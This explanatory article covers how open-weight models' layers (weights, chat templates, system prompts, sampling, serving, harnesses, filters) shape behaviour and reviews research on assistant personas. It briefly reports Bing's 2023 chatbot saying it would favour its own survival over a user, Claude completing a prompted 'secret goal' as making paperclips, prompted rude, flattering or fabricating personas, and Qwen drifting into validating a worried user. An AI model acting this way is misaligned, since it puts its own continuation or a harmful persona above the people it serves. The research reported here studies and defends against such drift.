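# How running open-weight models, and writing one's own prompts and harnesses, changes what a model does

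## From model weights to an answer: what each layer does

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next fragment is, then software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This loop produces the replies in a chat window. Several other layers sit between the trained model and that window: a fixed format for conversations, instructions that the user never sees, settings that control how fragments are picked, the program that does the model's arithmetic, tools, and filters. The vendor (the company that trained the model) controls most of these layers if the model is closed. An open-weight model is one whose learned numbers anyone can download and run, so the user can take over nearly all of them.

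The same model may behave differently in its vendor's app, through an API, on a rented server and on the user's own machine. People who build and study these systems disagree about what most shapes a model's behaviour. Some say its training, others the instructions and software around it, and others whoever holds the weights, since that person can change everything else.

### Weights and post-training

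A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes most of the layers described here along with its models. Its DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses about 49 billion of them to compute each token, a word or part of a word that the model handles as a unit. Running the model does not change the weights, however long the conversation, so an earlier message affects a later answer only because it is still in the text given to the model.

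Training comes in two stages. In the first, DeepSeek trained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens of text. This produces a base model, which continues a document plausibly and may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with a particular manner and limits. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for different domains, using example answers and then reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. It then trained a single model to match the specialists on text that this model had written. DeepSeek offers both the base model and the finished assistant for download.

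A downloader can also train the finished model further, which is called fine-tuning, but usually cannot repeat the original training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases. None came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so "open-weight" is the more accurate term.

### The chat template and the system prompt

The chat template is the fixed format for converting a conversation from a list of messages into the single string that the model takes as input. It adds special markers for the start of the text, the start of the user's turn, and the start and end of the assistant's turn. During post-training, the model learned from many strings in this format to write a reply after the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

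Besides marking who is speaking, the template can also affect how much a model reasons before answering. DeepSeek built its V3.1 model so that the same weights can either reason at length first or answer immediately, depending on the last marker in the string. The model writes out its reasoning if that marker opens a reasoning block, and goes straight to the answer if it closes one. In the V4 format, programmers can also set a "reasoning effort" level, which DeepSeek implements purely as English text at the start of the string. The default level adds nothing, and the next one up adds a paragraph that begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted."

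In an ordinary V4 chat, the template also removes the reasoning from the assistant's earlier replies once the user writes again, so the model can no longer refer back to it. The template keeps that reasoning when the conversation involves tools.

Vendors ship the template in different forms. DeepSeek supplies V4's as Python scripts instead of the usual template file, and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, contains its own version of the format. Moonshot AI did something similar with its Kimi K3 model. A contributor to the discussion on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page pointed out that programs that look for a template file won't find one, so other people have to rebuild it and may make mistakes.

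The system prompt is a set of instructions that whoever deploys the model places before the conversation. It can be very short. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-R1-0528 Overview* (2025) reprints DeepSeek's description of the two-sentence system prompt its website and app used for that model. The first sentence named the assistant and its maker, and the second gave the current date, which matters because a model has no clock.

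Other hidden text can be much longer. When a user of the same app switched on web search, the app placed the search results first, then nine points of instruction, then the user's question. The points included instructions to keep lists to about ten items and to make creative pieces as long as possible. So when a user asked for an essay with search switched on, the model also received instructions about its length that the user had not written.

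### Sampling settings

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary (129,280 of them in V4) a score. The serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The main setting is the temperature, $T$, which enters like this:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ is the chance of drawing it. If only two tokens can be drawn and the first scores one point higher, the software draws the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 84% of the time at 0.6. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 100%, and the text varies less from one attempt to the next. A second common setting, top-p, excludes the least likely tokens. The software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to $p$ and draws only from those, so a value of 1 excludes nothing.

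Recommended values differ between models and even between modes of one model. DeepSeek recommends 1.0 for both settings when people run V4 themselves, whereas its app ran R1-0528 at a temperature of 0.6. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6* guide gives a temperature of 1.0 for Moonshot's model with reasoning on and 0.6 with it off.

The server may also apply a different temperature from the one a programmer requests. According to Moonshot's description of its earlier Kimi K2 model, reprinted by the hosting company FriendliAI, one of Moonshot's own interfaces multiplies the requested temperature by 0.6. If a developer moves a script that requests 1.0 from that interface to a private server that doesn't rescale the temperature, the text will be more varied, even though the weights and the requested temperature are the same.

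### Serving software and numerical precision

Serving software, such as vLLM or SGLang, loads the weights onto graphics processors (GPUs), applies the template, does the arithmetic, draws the tokens and returns the text. A model that reasons before answering produces its reasoning, its answer and any tool requests as one stream, so the software uses one program, called a parser, to separate the reasoning from the answer and another to recognise tool requests. For Kimi K2.5, SGLang's *Kimi-K2.5* guide tells operators to name both parsers explicitly when they start the server. If the operator omits the tool parser, the model may still write a valid request, but the software will not recognise it.

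The other choice at this layer is precision, the number of bits the software uses for each weight. Storing weights with fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory but rounds their values. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes already quantized, with four bits for each weight inside its "experts" and eight bits for most of the others. Experts are parallel parts of the network. V4-Pro's configuration lists 384 in a layer, from which the model selects six for each token. Four bits allow sixteen codes, which in DeepSeek's conversion script stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Each block of 32 weights shares a multiplier that scales these values to fit the weights in that block.

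People short of memory use even fewer bits per weight. One volunteer in the Kimi K3 discussion has prepared versions with nominally two bits and one bit per weight. These files keep the model's name, but their weights differ from the original's, so the scores they produce also differ to some degree.

### The harness and the agent loop

A model on its own can only produce text. To search the web, edit a file or run a program, it needs a harness, which is software that selects the model's input, carries out its actions and controls when it stops. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model together with a harness, and divides the harness's work into six jobs: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification.

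One of DeepSeek's test cases for the V4 format contains a complete round of the basic loop. The string begins with a system prompt and descriptions of two tools, one for weather reports and one for web search. A user asks about the weather in Beijing. The model writes a request in a fixed format, with the name of the weather tool, the city and the unit of temperature, and ends its turn. No tool has run yet. The harness then detects the request, runs the weather program and adds the result (22 degrees and sunny) to the string. The model reads the whole string again and writes either another request or, as in this test case, an answer. In a long coding task the loop may repeat hundreds of times, until the model stops requesting tools or the harness ends the loop.

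V4's format has no separate marker for a tool's turn, so the tool's result comes back inside a user's turn, wrapped in a tag that distinguishes it from text a person wrote.

### Filters and routing

Vendors and hosts can also add filters, programs that check incoming messages or outgoing answers against a policy and may block or replace them. Filters are separate from the weights, so the download doesn't include them. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) list filters, prompt templates, quantization tools and serving software as separate components, each with its own dependencies. They also point out that a company selling access through an API (an interface that lets a program send text to a hosted model and get text back) can change the model unilaterally.

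Routing decides which model, or which path through the software, handles a request. Mozilla notes in its comparison of leading models that two closed ones, Fable 5 and Sol, were scored "as deployed systems with fallbacks". In such a system, another model can handle some requests, so the score measures their combined performance.

DeepSeek's format shows routing on a smaller scale. If the software adds a certain marker after a user's message, V4 writes a single word, "Search" or "Answer", and the software can then route the message accordingly. Other markers make the model write a title for the conversation, write search queries, or classify how authoritative the sources for an answer need to be. The downloaded weights can do all of this too, but only if the software running them inserts the markers.

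### One question, two deployments

The table shows the full string that DeepSeek V4 receives when a user asks "What is the capital of France?" with reasoning switched off. Markers are described in words and set in italics. The left column follows the app-style strings in DeepSeek's test cases, translated from Chinese. The right column shows what the model receives on a user's own machine when the user has set no system prompt.

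| In the style of the vendor's app | Own machine, no system prompt |
| --- | --- |
| *start of text* | *start of text* |
| This assistant is DeepSeek, created by the company DeepSeek. | |
| *latest reminder* | |
| 2026-02-21, Saturday, Guangzhou, App, Chinese | |
| *user's turn opens* | *user's turn opens* |
| What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? |
| *assistant's turn opens* | *assistant's turn opens* |
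| *reasoning block closes* | *reasoning block closes* |

The extra lines hardly matter for this question. They would matter for "What day is it?", "Who made you?" or "Where can I eat tonight?", because the string on the right contains no date, maker or city, so the model can answer only from its training.

The left column is a reconstruction, not a recording of the live app. DeepSeek wrote these strings to test its software, and another of them contains two dates eleven months apart. Still, the identity line closely matches the one DeepSeek confirmed for its app in 2025.

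The full test case behind the left column is longer. Its user asks about combining two medicines, and the question is followed by a rule for citing sources and a description of three tools for searching the web, opening pages and finding text in them. This added text presumably comes from a special "developer" role, which DeepSeek reserves for its internal search system and which its official API does not accept. Somebody running the weights can build that string character by character, although a paying customer of the API cannot send it in that form.

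### Who controls each layer

People commonly reach an open-weight model in one of four ways. They can use the vendor's chat app, which is its own website or application, or the vendor's API, where the user's program sends requests to the vendor's servers. They can also use a host, which is another company that serves the model, usually through an API. Or they can run the serving software on their own machine. The table shows the usual division of control, though individual products vary.

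| Layer | Vendor's chat app | Vendor's API | Another host | Own machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights and post-training | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor trains, host picks the copy | Vendor trains, user can retrain |
| Chat template | Vendor | Vendor | Host | User |
| System prompt | Vendor | User | User | User |
| Sampling settings | Vendor | User, within the vendor's rules | User, within the host's rules | User |
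| Serving software and precision | Vendor | Vendor | Host | User |
| Harness | Vendor | User | User | User |
| Filters and routing | Vendor | Vendor | Host | User, if there are any |

Moving from the app to the API gives users control of the system prompt and the harness, but they still can't see the finished string because the vendor's server assembles it. If they move to another host, a third party controls the template and the precision, and may not disclose its choices. To inspect every layer except the training itself, users have to run the model on their own machine.

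Few individuals own the equipment needed to run the largest models, so in practice the user is an organisation or rents the servers. The deployment report *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on two servers with eight data-centre GPUs each. The weights alone took up about 103 gigabytes on each GPU. Smaller models can run on a consumer graphics card. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that such models matched the best systems from a year or less earlier, according to the summary in its *Open-weight models*.

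### The strongest open-weight models in late 2026

Choosing an open-weight model means giving up some capability, though less than it might seem. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far each leading open-weight model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

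These figures grow by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. The figures also exclude anything the closed laboratories have built but not released, as Raschka notes.

The gap also depends on how it is measured. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that, on another index from the same testing firm, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its launch. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In October 2026, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai.

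## The view that training fixes behaviour

Some of the people who build leading models think that the layers around the weights have fairly little effect on what a model does. On this view, a harness or system prompt can allow or obstruct a model's behaviour, but training has already determined which behaviours are available. People make this claim about both how well agents work and the character of an assistant. The evidence about character is much richer, because researchers can look for a character inside open weights. The evidence about agents still comes mostly from the reports of a few builders.

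### Agents as thin wrappers

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, called its harness "the thinnest possible wrapper over the model" in a podcast quoted by Latent.Space's newsletter issue *Is Harness Engineering real?* (2026). He added that the source code contained no great secrets because the "secret sauce" was all in the model. His team had been rewriting the program from scratch every three or four weeks, and it had become simpler.

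Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, expects the scaffolds that people now build on top of reasoning models to become unnecessary. He bases this on what happened to earlier scaffolds. Before reasoning models existed, engineers built elaborate systems that called a model such as GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning out of it. OpenAI then trained models that reason before they answer. According to Brown, these models did well when given only the question, and the older systems often made them perform worse. He also expects a single unified model to make routers unnecessary.

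Training can absorb software that makes up for an ability the model lacks, as in Brown's example, but it can't absorb the part of a harness that gives a model access to files and tools. So "thin" is best taken to mean that a harness needs little beyond the basic loop of request, action and result. Both men work for companies that sell models, while the people who argue for big harnesses usually sell harnesses, as Latent.Space notes.

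### One character out of many

The argument about character starts from how a base model learns. The text it learns to predict comes from people with aims and moods, so it needs some representation of those people to predict well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was given the opening of a story in which Linda wants a reference from David, a former colleague who secretly wants the same job, and it continued the story by having David write her a lukewarm one.

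Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use "persona" for any character that a model can simulate. They argue that pre-training gives a model a very large stock of personas, and that post-training selects one of them, "the Assistant", and refines it. On this view, someone who talks to a chatbot is mostly talking to the Assistant, and would predict what the chatbot will do by asking what that character would do.

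The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. This is Bayes' rule:

$$P(h \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, h)\,P(h)$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis about the Assistant (that it is sarcastic, say), $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the reply the trainers want. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model starts with 1% of its weight on a sarcastic Assistant, and that a sarcastic character would give a certain reply ten times as often as a sincere one. Training on one such reply raises the weight to 9%, a second raises it to 50% and a third to 91%. Marks and colleagues think the literal version of this view, in which fine-tuning only reweights hypotheses, is too strong for the evidence.

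The account does explain some results that otherwise look odd. When researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Nobody had trained it on the number of states, but a person who uses those names probably lives in that period. Researchers also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with half a sentence about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, the stock goal in stories about AI takeover. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that answer, so it presumably came from the stories.

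A coin-toss test gives more direct support to the idea that post-training changes a model deeply. Marks and colleagues wrote a user message that offered two tasks, a harmless one for heads and a harmful one for tails, and ended just before the result of the toss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty variants of the message, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. Post-training had therefore changed how the model predicts a coin toss even in the user's message, which the Assistant doesn't write.

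The character depends on the chat template, though. When the researchers sent Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued them as part of a programmer's notebook file and produced several lines of metadata. The researchers also do not claim that their account is complete, and they leave open whether anything in the network besides the persona could pursue its own goals.

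### The assistant axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this default character inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and leviathan, and put the same 240 questions to each model in every role. While the models answered, they recorded the activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to each token. Averaging these over a role's answers gives one vector for that role. They then subtracted the average role from the default assistant:

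$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\bar{h}_r$$

The result, $v$, is the assistant axis. A model's position along it measures how much the model is acting as its usual assistant at that moment. The axis lies close to the direction in which the roles differ most. Roles fall in nearly the same order along that direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92, although a different company trained each one.

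Much of this structure seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. The base models then completed "My job is to" more often with supportive, professional roles such as therapist or consultant, and less often with religious ones. Post-training appears to have moved the models towards one end of a scale that pre-training had already created, as one would expect from the persona selection model.

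Post-training holds a model to its default more firmly in some kinds of conversation than in others. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to fifteen turns, with no system prompt. All three models they tested stayed close to their default when the subject was coding or writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one case, the simulated user mentioned that relatives were worried about them, and Qwen told the user they were "touching the edges of something real".

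The user's latest message predicted much of the next answer's position on the axis ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77), but very little of the change from the previous answer (about 0.10). So the subject of the latest message seems to matter more than how far the model has already drifted. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant persona.

They also tried tightening the tether while the model runs. Their method, activation capping, adjusts the activations $h$ at several layers of the network whenever their component along the axis (with $v$ scaled to length one) falls below a threshold $\tau$:

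$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The formula raises the component to $\tau$ if it is below that threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assign a harmful persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. This is a slight problem for the view that training fixes behaviour, because capping doesn't change the weights and anybody who runs the model can add or remove it.

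The users in these conversations were simulated, and the models were fairly small and answered without a reasoning stage. The drift may be weaker in the much larger models of late 2026, but these experiments don't show whether it is.

### Training a character into a model

Vendors publish little about how they shape an assistant's personality. The RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the subject as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. In the fullest open attempt, *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues trained eleven personas into each of three small open-weight models. The personas included humorous, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious assistants.

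The method begins with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous constitution, for example, includes a statement that the assistant is not afraid to tease gently, as long as it stays respectful.

The next stage is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. The larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the constitution in its system prompt and answers a set of questions in character. The small model answers the same questions without the constitution. Training then adjusts the small model's weights to make answers like the larger model's more likely and answers like its own earlier ones less likely. The small model thus learns to behave as the constitution describes without having it in its prompt.

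In the last stage, introspection, the partly trained model generates 10,000 texts about itself from ten prompts, one of which asks for a long Wikipedia-style biography. It also generates 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then train the model on all 12,000 texts to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. For instance, a Llama model with a nonchalant persona wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

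One test checks whether the persona lasts. The original model, before any character training, writes the first reply in a conversation. The user then writes "Tell me more", and the trained model has to continue from a reply in the ordinary assistant's voice. A separate program, trained to recognise the eleven personas, guesses which one wrote the second reply. The table gives the program's F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications into one number. A score of 1 means it identified every persona correctly. Each column shows the score for one of the three models, averaged over all the personas.

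| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distillation only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Distillation and introspection | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The difference between training and prompting appeared most clearly when Maiya and colleagues told models to stop role-playing and answer naturally. Models given a persona by a system prompt often went back to the generic assistant, whereas trained models mostly kept the new character. Training also made different models more alike. The researchers ranked about 150 traits by how often each model chose to express them, and the average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution.

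This is probably the best experimental support for the view, but all three models have fewer than ten billion weights. GLM 4.5 Air was also both the teacher and the judge of which traits a model expressed, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce circularity. The experiment also shows that outsiders can replace a vendor's default character after downloading the weights, so the "training" need not be the vendor's.

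### Training also sets how much a prompt matters

Some models' behaviour depends on the prompt more than others'. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the difference to post-training. It compares imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a program checks only the final answer, so a correct attempt earns the reward whatever its style.

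Oh and colleagues gave models sixteen personas, including a maths expert, a carpenter and a kindergartener, and divided each model's accuracy under its worst persona by its accuracy under its best. A score of 1 means the persona made no difference. On 500 competition maths problems, Qwen3 8B scored 0.96 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.71. They conclude that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes models less sensitive to persona prompts, because the Qwen3 family's post-training relies on it and the Llama family's does not.

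That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the gap narrows in larger models, to 0.97 for Qwen3 32B against 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3 8B is also far better at these problems, which leaves less room for a persona to hurt its performance. And most of the Qwen3 models, including the 8B, got their steadiness by imitating larger Qwen models that had been through the reinforcement learning.

Oh and colleagues also ran a controlled test, in which every version started from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the same set of easier maths problems. These are the results on the 500 competition problems:

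| Further training | Accuracy, worst persona | Accuracy, average | Stability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.6% | 42.5% | 0.619 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 30.3% | 34.6% | 0.805 |
| Reinforcement on checkable answers | 34.0% | 46.8% | 0.675 |
| The same reinforcement, with varied personas in the prompts | 41.0% | 47.1% | 0.818 |

In the controlled test, imitation gave a steadier model than plain reinforcement, though mostly by lowering the model's best results. This contradicts the general claim that reinforcement beats imitation on stability. The evidence still supports the findings that training can make persona prompts matter much less and that including personas in the reinforcement works best.

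Their mathematics suggests why. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $\mu$ under some persona. In an idealised version of reinforcement with personas in the prompts, its accuracy afterwards is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\mu}{k\mu + 1 - \mu}$$

where $k$ is greater than 1 and grows as the training allows the model to move further from where it started. With $k = 10$, a persona that gave 30% accuracy rises to 81%, and one that gave 50% rises to 91%. The worse persona gains more, so the ratio between them goes from 0.60 to 0.89.

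A model that behaves steadily may be less able to play a part. When Oh and colleagues asked models to answer maths problems as a kindergartener would, a judge model rated Llama 3.1 8B more convincing than Qwen3 32B in half of the comparisons and less convincing in a third. Training that rewards only the right answer may be the cause.

### The objection that other personas remain

The main difficulty for the view is that post-training sets a default character without removing the alternatives, and a short instruction can be enough to bring one out. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested system prompts that ask for a flattering, fabricating, rude, apathetic or evil assistant. A judge model rated the answers on a scale from 100, for no trace of the persona, to 0, for a persona that dominates every answer. With a prompt asking for rudeness, the ordinary releases of Qwen3.5-9B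 and Gemma-4-12B both scored 0, and with one asking for flattery they scored 0.5 and 0.2. Apathy was the hardest to bring out of the four personas in the main results, but the three smaller models still scored only between 21 and 41.

A defender can reply that the persona selection model already allows for this. In its formal statement, post-training leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, and whatever the language model reads at run time narrows that distribution further. The prompt therefore selects the rude assistant from among those that training made possible.

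A defender of this view can add that training could also remove a model's tendency to adopt a persona when prompted, and Li and colleagues show that this is at least partly true. For each persona, they had a model answer the same questions in that persona and in a desirable opposite one, and computed the direction in which its activations differed. They then trained the weights so that a prompt asking for the persona no longer moved the activations in that direction. Across four personas and three models, scores on new questions and newly worded prompts rose to between 75.5 and 100.

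The edit lowered average results on general tests by as much as 5.7 points, and repeatedly rewording the request brought back some of the flattery and fabrication in the Llama model.

The reply works, but it concedes much of the original claim. It replaces "training fixes behaviour" with "training fixes the default, the range of alternatives and how easily a prompt can elicit them". The revised claim is substantial and well supported, but nobody can use it to predict how a particular deployment behaves without also knowing the instructions in its prompt.

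### What to expect if the view is right

If a user stops using the vendor's app and runs the same model with no system prompt, any behaviour that came from post-training should remain, including the model's manner and its refusals, political ones among them. Traits that came only from the app's hidden instructions should disappear. Adding a persona should change the tone a great deal. It should change accuracy on checkable tasks much less, especially in a model whose training included many personas.

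If training fixes behaviour, moving a model to another host should change almost nothing, provided the host uses the same weights, template and settings. Answers would still vary by chance and because of rounding. Any larger difference should have an ordinary technical cause, such as a faulty template. The request for a cat poem shows how badly a model can behave with no template at all.

If Cherny and Brown are right, a strong model should stay ahead of a weak one when both are given a new harness, and the advantage of an elaborate harness over the basic loop should shrink with each generation of models. They can accept that a coding agent does worse if its harness gives it no way to run tests. It would count against their view if elaborate harnesses kept a large lead over simple ones with the same tools, even as models improved.

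## The view that the prompt and the harness set behaviour

Like the persona selection model, the opposing view starts from the fact that a language model can continue text in many voices. People who hold this view think behaviour depends mainly on what selects the voice at run time, which is mostly the system prompt and the conversation so far for a chatbot, and mostly the harness for an agent. The view therefore combines a claim about character with a claim about competence, and different people make these claims on different evidence.

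### Language models as role-players

Early writers on advanced AI imagined an agent that pursues a goal, a genie that follows orders or an oracle that answers questions. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, the pseudonymous writer Janus argued in the September 2022 essay "Simulators" that models such as GPT are instead simulators, which can run any number of characters without being any of them.

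*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applied this idea to chatbots. To make a simple chatbot from a base model, a developer needs a program that alternates the user's text with the model's, and an opening text that describes the assistant and gives some sample dialogue. The model then writes the most plausible continuation, which is whatever a person fitting that description would say next. Each new message adds to the description or overrides part of it, so a user can lead the model, deliberately or not, into a role that its designers did not intend.

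Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improviser, because it doesn't settle on a part in advance. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which the model has to "think of" an object. It has not chosen one. It only gives answers that are consistent with its earlier answers, and if the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Roles work the same way. In symbols, with $c$ for the context, $r$ for a role and $y$ for the next piece of text:

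$$P(y \mid c) = \sum_r P(r \mid c)\,P(y \mid r, c)$$

On this view, as in the persona selection model, training sets the starting odds of each role and the context then shifts the weights $P(r \mid c)$. The two views differ on how far a context can still shift those weights after post-training.

Shanahan and colleagues mention that a model could write its object down in hidden reasoning before answering. This works only if the software keeps that reasoning between turns. In an ordinary chat, DeepSeek's V4 template would delete the note before the second question.

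The account has a large gap. Its authors discuss base models and call the effect of fine-tuning on their metaphor "unclear". Their most striking example doesn't separate the effects of prompting and fine-tuning. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-4, told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. ChatGPT, also running GPT-4, described its use of "I" as a mere linguistic convention. The two products had different prompts, but they may also have had different fine-tuning.

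### Does safety depend on the deployment, and does character?

In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that most safety questions make no sense until someone specifies the setting in which a model will run. Their main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The text is an ordinary email, and the harm lies in the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, for example in email scanners.

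Traditional safety engineers already assess a system in the setting where it will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that they assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, whereas work on frontier AI typically considers the model apart from any application.

The phishing argument doesn't apply to character as it stands, because it depends on information that the model lacks. Rudeness and flattery are in the reply itself, and a reader can usually recognise them without knowing how the reply will be used. Character is closer to the exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, such as reciting memorised copyrighted text. They also say their claim is mainly about misuse and applies "less strongly" to failures such as bias and toxicity.

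A similar argument applies to character. The persona tests in the previous section showed that one line in a system prompt can make an ordinary assistant rude, so testing an assistant's manner without its system prompt measures only one of many deployments. This dependence is easier to reduce, because developers can train a model to resist a rude persona but no training can enable it to determine where a link leads.

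Cullen O'Keefe, who writes the newsletter Jural Networks, wrote *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) in reply to the essay. He thinks that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either entirely. That seems right, at least for character.

### One step of the loop

The claim about agents needs an exact definition of a harness. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines it as three procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$, where $C_h$ chooses the context, $U_h$ carries out actions and updates the state, and $T_h$ determines when to stop. An agent is the pair $(m, h)$, where $m$ is the model. On a task $x$, the harness repeats a short cycle while $T_h(s_t) = 0$, where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$.

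Some tasks in *MedicalHarness* require an agent to find a fact, such as a dose, in a patient's history of 70 to 100 dialogue sessions. The history is stored as files and is too long for the model to read at once. Suppose an agent is partway through one of these tasks.

1. The state $s_t$ contains the files, the steps so far and the remaining budget. $T_h$ checks it, finds budget left and no final answer, and returns 0.
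2. $C_h$ builds the context, $c_t = C_h(s_t)$, from the instructions, the descriptions of the tools and as much of the history as it has room for.
3. The model reads $c_t$ and writes an action $a_t$, perhaps a request to search the files for the name of a drug. In symbols, $a_t \sim \pi_m(\cdot \mid c_t)$, where $\pi_m$ stands for the model's probabilities over possible responses.
4. $U_h$ takes the state, the action and the task, runs the search, collects the matching lines as the observation $o_t$, and saves them in the new state $s_{t+1}$.

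The model does only the third of these steps, and its only input is $c_t$. If $C_h$ later replaces old steps with a summary that omits the dose, the model has to look for the dose again, however capable it is. The system prompt also enters through $C_h$, so by this definition anyone who writes a system prompt changes the harness.

### The binding constraint thesis

The definition doesn't settle whether $m$ or $h$ matters more. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that it is often $h$. Their "binding constraint thesis" covers long tasks, with many steps of tool use and error recovery, and leading models of comparable strength. Let $B(M, H)$ be the score of model $M$ in harness $H$. They compare two variances:

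$$HV(M) = \mathrm{Var}_H[B(M,H)], \qquad MV(H) = \mathrm{Var}_M[B(M,H)]$$

According to the thesis, changing the harness around one model often produces at least as much variation as changing the model inside one harness.

Their explanation comes from control theory. A heater at a fixed setting gives out the same heat whatever the room's temperature. A thermostat measures the temperature and switches the heater on or off, which a more powerful heater can't do by itself. In this analogy, the model is the heater and the harness is the thermostat, or controller. The model keeps nothing from one step to the next except what the harness puts back into its context.

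Zhang and colleagues name three properties of the controller. An agent is stable if its expected distance from the goal doesn't grow from one step to the next. Context drift is how far the context has moved from the original task. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a fault and the model receiving a correction. If the harness detects a failed tool at step 12 and the model receives the correction at step 15, the lag is three steps, during which the model acts on false information.

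This explains why a harness can matter so much, but it understates the model's role. In the basic loop, the harness passes an error message back, and the model has to work out what went wrong and what to try next. A better model should do both better in the same harness. But Zhang and colleagues write that the response to a fault "does not improve when the model is upgraded". They also did not measure drift, lag or recovery in their experiment, so the control theory remains an interpretation of the results.

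The finding also depends on which models count as "comparable". Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three harnesses and found that harness variance averaged 7.8 times model variance, but they had chosen models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and harnesses that ranged from minimal to elaborate. A wider choice of models would have lowered the ratio. *MedicalHarness*, which used five open-weight models of different sizes, attributes only about a quarter of the variation in scores to the harness and its interaction with the model. Both results can be right, since the thesis excludes models of very unequal strength. Zhang and colleagues concede that they have no clean test of comparability, because leaderboard scores also depend on harnesses.

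The interaction between model and harness can also mislead. It is the part of the variation that arises because some harnesses suit some models better. Zhang and colleagues at one point count it on the harness's side, but *MedicalHarness* contains a short proof that it adds equally to both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\overline{HV} - \overline{MV} = \frac{SS_H - SS_M}{N}$$

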